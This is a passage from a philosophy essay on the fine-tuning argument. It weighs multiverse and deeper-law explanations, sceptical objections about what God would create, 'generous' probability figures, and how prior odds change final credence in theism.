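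A multiverse could account for all the constants at once. Hincks describes a version in which inflation always continues somewhere but keeps ending in small pockets, each of which becomes a universe. If the constants take random values in each pocket, and there are enough pockets, some of them will permit life. Barnes objects that there is no standard model of the multiverse to test, that nobody knows how to assign probabilities when there are infinitely many universes, and that the mechanism producing them might need fine-tuning too. These objections are good reasons for a low credence in the multiverse but not for a credence of zero, and even a credence of one in a thousand would limit the likelihood ratio to 1000.

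The credence also must not already rely on the constants. Someone who believes in a multiverse mainly because it would explain why the constants permit life can't use that belief to work out how probable such constants were. That would count the same evidence twice, as in Monton's problem about people who have already counted life towards their belief in God.

White has questioned whether a multiverse would explain anything about *this* universe. Suppose that one universe in a thousand permits life and that there are 10,000 of them. Some universe almost certainly permits life, but the probability that ours does is still one in a thousand, because the others have no influence on it. Similarly, someone who walks into a casino and sees a double six can't infer that people have been rolling dice there all night. If White is right, a multiverse doesn't raise P(C|N,R), and only deeper laws can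 provide a floor.

The usual reply is that the visitor could have walked in on any roll, but we could only have found ourselves in a universe with life. The visitor would be right to infer many rolls if somebody had promised to wake him when a double six came up. Whether our situation is like that depends on whether we might have existed in one of the other universes, and philosophers disagree about this. Someone who is unsure can still set a lower bound on the probability of life-permitting constants. With a credence of 0.1 in a suitable multiverse and 0.1 in the view that White is wrong, that bound would be about 0.01.

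### Whether anyone can know what God would make

The second number, P(C|T,R), raises a different problem, because physicists can't calculate what God would want. Graham Oppy doubts that we can conclude much about what kind of universe a designer would produce, and Jan Narveson sees no credible reason why God would have made the universe one way or another, or at all. *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics* (Manson 2018) defends people who think the probability is inscrutable, meaning that we can't estimate it. An all-powerful God could create physical life, non-physical life or both, could sustain life by miracle in a hostile universe, and could make things nobody has imagined. If we don't know how many options God has, we can't tell how probable any one of them is.

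Holding R fixed removes some of these options, since a God who wants other minds can't then give them to pure spirits or clouds of hydrogen. Those options may make R less likely given theism, but P(R|T) already accounts for that, and under the equality premise R is no less likely given theism than given naturalism. God could still sustain complex bodies by miracle, or make no minds at all.

Donahue replied to these sceptics in 2024 that their arguments prove too much. If the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, hardly anyone would reject this as evidence for God on the grounds that we don't know what God would write. Donahue thinks this shows only that ignorance of God's mind doesn't always prevent us from estimating what God would do. The probability of life-permitting constants might still be extremely low, so the defender needs a positive reason to think that it isn't.

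He doesn't think Barnes provides one by denying that God could have anything like 10<sup>136</sup> equally plausible reasons for making a universe, because reasons are easy to invent. God might want a universe with exactly three electrons, or one with a cosmological constant just outside the life-permitting range. Every setting of the constants is finely tuned for something, even if only for a universe with a particular number of neutrons.

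Donahue argues that life stands out because it is objectively valuable. People who can love and understand each other are valuable in a way that three electrons are not. Following the philosopher Michael Rota, he holds that if we can see a powerful reason for an agent to do something, and no comparable reason for the alternatives, we should give that action a non-negligible probability. We need not first rule out a designer with peculiar tastes. If astronomers found the first thousand digits of pi in the faint radiation left over from the early universe, we would suspect a designer even though some minds might dislike mathematics.

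The argument doesn't require us to believe in objective value. If we give objective value a credence of one in a billion, and a designer would make life with a probability of one in a billion if objective value exists, then the probability that a designer would make life is at least 10<sup>−18</sup>. That is 10<sup>118</sup> times Barnes's figure for naturalism.

Manson has also argued that if God has infinite value, creating people can't increase total value, so God has no reason to do it. Donahue replies that God could create people for their own sake. That seems right, since parents don't usually have children to improve the world's balance of value. A harder question is whether a universe with as much suffering as ours is good on the whole. Donahue claims only that, for all we know, the reasons for making it are not outweighed. This is enough to keep the probability that God would make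 it from being absurdly small, but not to make it high.

This causes trouble for sceptical theists, who answer the problem of evil by saying that we have little insight into what God would do or allow. If so, it is hard to see how they could know that God would probably want life. Boyce (2026), in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument*, argues that they can accept both positions. Atheists have the opposite problem if they say that God would never have allowed so much suffering but that nobody can guess whether God would want living creatures. They need to explain why we could know the first but not the second.

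Donahue answers Sinhababu's objection by treating our psychophysical laws as background knowledge. He compares them to the exact position of a fingerprint on a gun. That position may be equally improbable whether or not the defendant is guilty, so the jury can take it as given and ask whose print it is. He says that this is allowed only if both hypotheses give the background fact the same probability, and that naturalism gives us no reason to expect our laws. The equal-probability requirement is too strict, since we could instead include the likelihood ratio of the laws in the calculation. The claim about naturalism is doubtful for naturalists who are physicalists. The fingerprint example also shows why we should check whether the probabilities are equal, since a print on the trigger could mean something quite different from a print on the barrel.

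### Generous numbers

Some defenders propose a number that they think anyone should accept, instead of trying to say what God would probably do. Hawthorne and Isaacs use the example of a one-in-a-million probability that God would create life through laws like ours, a figure far larger than 10<sup>−136</sup>.

The one-in-a-million figure in this example already covers the restrictive laws, because they are among the laws we live under, so it is an estimate of P(R and C|T). This equals P(R|T) × P(C|T,R), so if P(R|T) is 1/1000, then P(C|T,R) is also 1/1000. If a critic multiplies one in a million by another small number because God would rarely choose restrictive laws, the critic counts the same doubt twice. For a fair comparison, we also have to use P(R and C|N), which equals P(R|N) × P(C|N,R) and cannot be larger than P(C|N,R).

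Manson denies that such numbers are generous. He considers a defender who offers the sceptic a probability of one in a billion and says that only the most hardened sceptic would refuse. The argument only needs a probability much greater than 10<sup>−136</sup>, and one in a billion is 10<sup>127</sup> times greater, so the defender has assumed nearly everything that the sceptic disputes. The offer sounds like a concession because one in a billion is tiny by everyday standards. Donahue agrees that a low probability on naturalism doesn't guarantee a higher one on theism. His chance of winning a particular lottery, for example, is tiny if God doesn't exist, and he has no reason to think it is any better if God does.

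Manson is right that the number needs a defence, but a modest one is enough. Life differs from a lottery ticket because we can see why a good God might want it. Anyone who gives at least 1 percent credence to the view that God would make living creatures one time in ten must put P(C|T,R) at 1/1000 or more. A sceptic can avoid this by refusing to assign any probability. Donahue allows for this by letting a person's credence be the whole range between 0 and 1. But then nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio, so the sceptic can't say that the constants are neutral or that they favour naturalism either.

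### The break-even point

If the equality premise is true, the constants favor theism only if P(C|T,R) is greater than P(C|N,R), and they favor neither side if the two are equal. If P(C|N,R) is 10<sup>−136</sup>, almost any opinion about God makes P(C|T,R) greater. But a slight credence in deeper laws or a multiverse could raise P(C|N,R) to 0.005, or 1 in 200. If P(C|T,R) were one in a million, the constants would then be evidence for naturalism by a factor of 5000.

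That last result is less bad for theism than it looks, because God could also have made a universe with deeper laws, or a multiverse. If M is as probable on theism as on naturalism, and makes life-permitting constants equally likely on both, then P(C|T,R) can't be less than 0.005 either. Any chance that God would choose the constants directly adds to this probability. If the chance of God doing so when M is false is one in a million, the ratio is almost exactly 1, and if it is one in ten, the ratio is about 21. A minimum probability shared by both hypotheses can therefore make the constants worthless as evidence for God, but not strong evidence against God.

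The final credence in theism also depends on the prior odds. The next table shows this credence for two people who accept the equality premise and think theism and naturalism are the only possibilities. One starts with odds of 1 to 9, the other with odds of 1 to 1,000,000.

| P(C\|T,R) | P(C\|N,R) | Likelihood ratio | Final credence from 1 to 9 | Final credence from 1 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
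| 1/1,000,000 | 10<sup>−136</sup> | 10<sup>130</sup> | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 5000 | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 69% | 0.002% |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 | 10% | 0.0001% |

In the first row the prior odds hardly matter. To resist a ratio of 10<sup>130</sup>, someone would have to start with odds on theism below one to 10<sup>130</sup>, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a philosophical question. Fowlie makes a similar observation about particle physics, where a sufficiently extreme prior can cancel a factor of 10<sup>32</sup>, though it would still be remarkable that the evidence changed our odds by so much. In the middle rows, people who agree about all the evidence can reasonably reach opposite conclusions because their priors differ.

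The constants also change the odds between different kinds of naturalism. In the example with a floor of 0.005, a naturalist starts with a credence of only 0.01 in M, but should be practically certain of M after learning that the constants permit life, because life-permitting constants were almost impossible without it. So the constants can be overwhelming evidence against the view that there is one universe whose constants have no explanation, but only weak evidence against naturalism as a whole.

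Some hypotheses are neither theism nor naturalism as defined here. The designer might have limited power or no interest in goodness, or, as the philosopher Philip Goff has suggested, the universe might be a mind that chose its own constants. Suppose we start with a credence of 0.8 in naturalism, 0.1 in theism and 0.1 in a designer of limited power. R is equally probable on all three, and life-permitting constants have a probability of 0.1 with either designer and 10<sup>−136</sup> on naturalism. The constants favour theism over naturalism by a factor of 10<sup>135</sup>, but our credence in theism rises only to about 0.5, because our credence in the limited designer rises by the same amount.

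Each of these rivals needs its own prior, its own likelihood for R, and its own likelihood for the constants. The equality premise doesn't give us the likelihood for R, because it compares only theism and naturalism. If the universe as a whole is conscious, for instance, we might expect minds in many kinds of matter, and restrictive laws would then count against Goff's hypothesis before we considered the constants.
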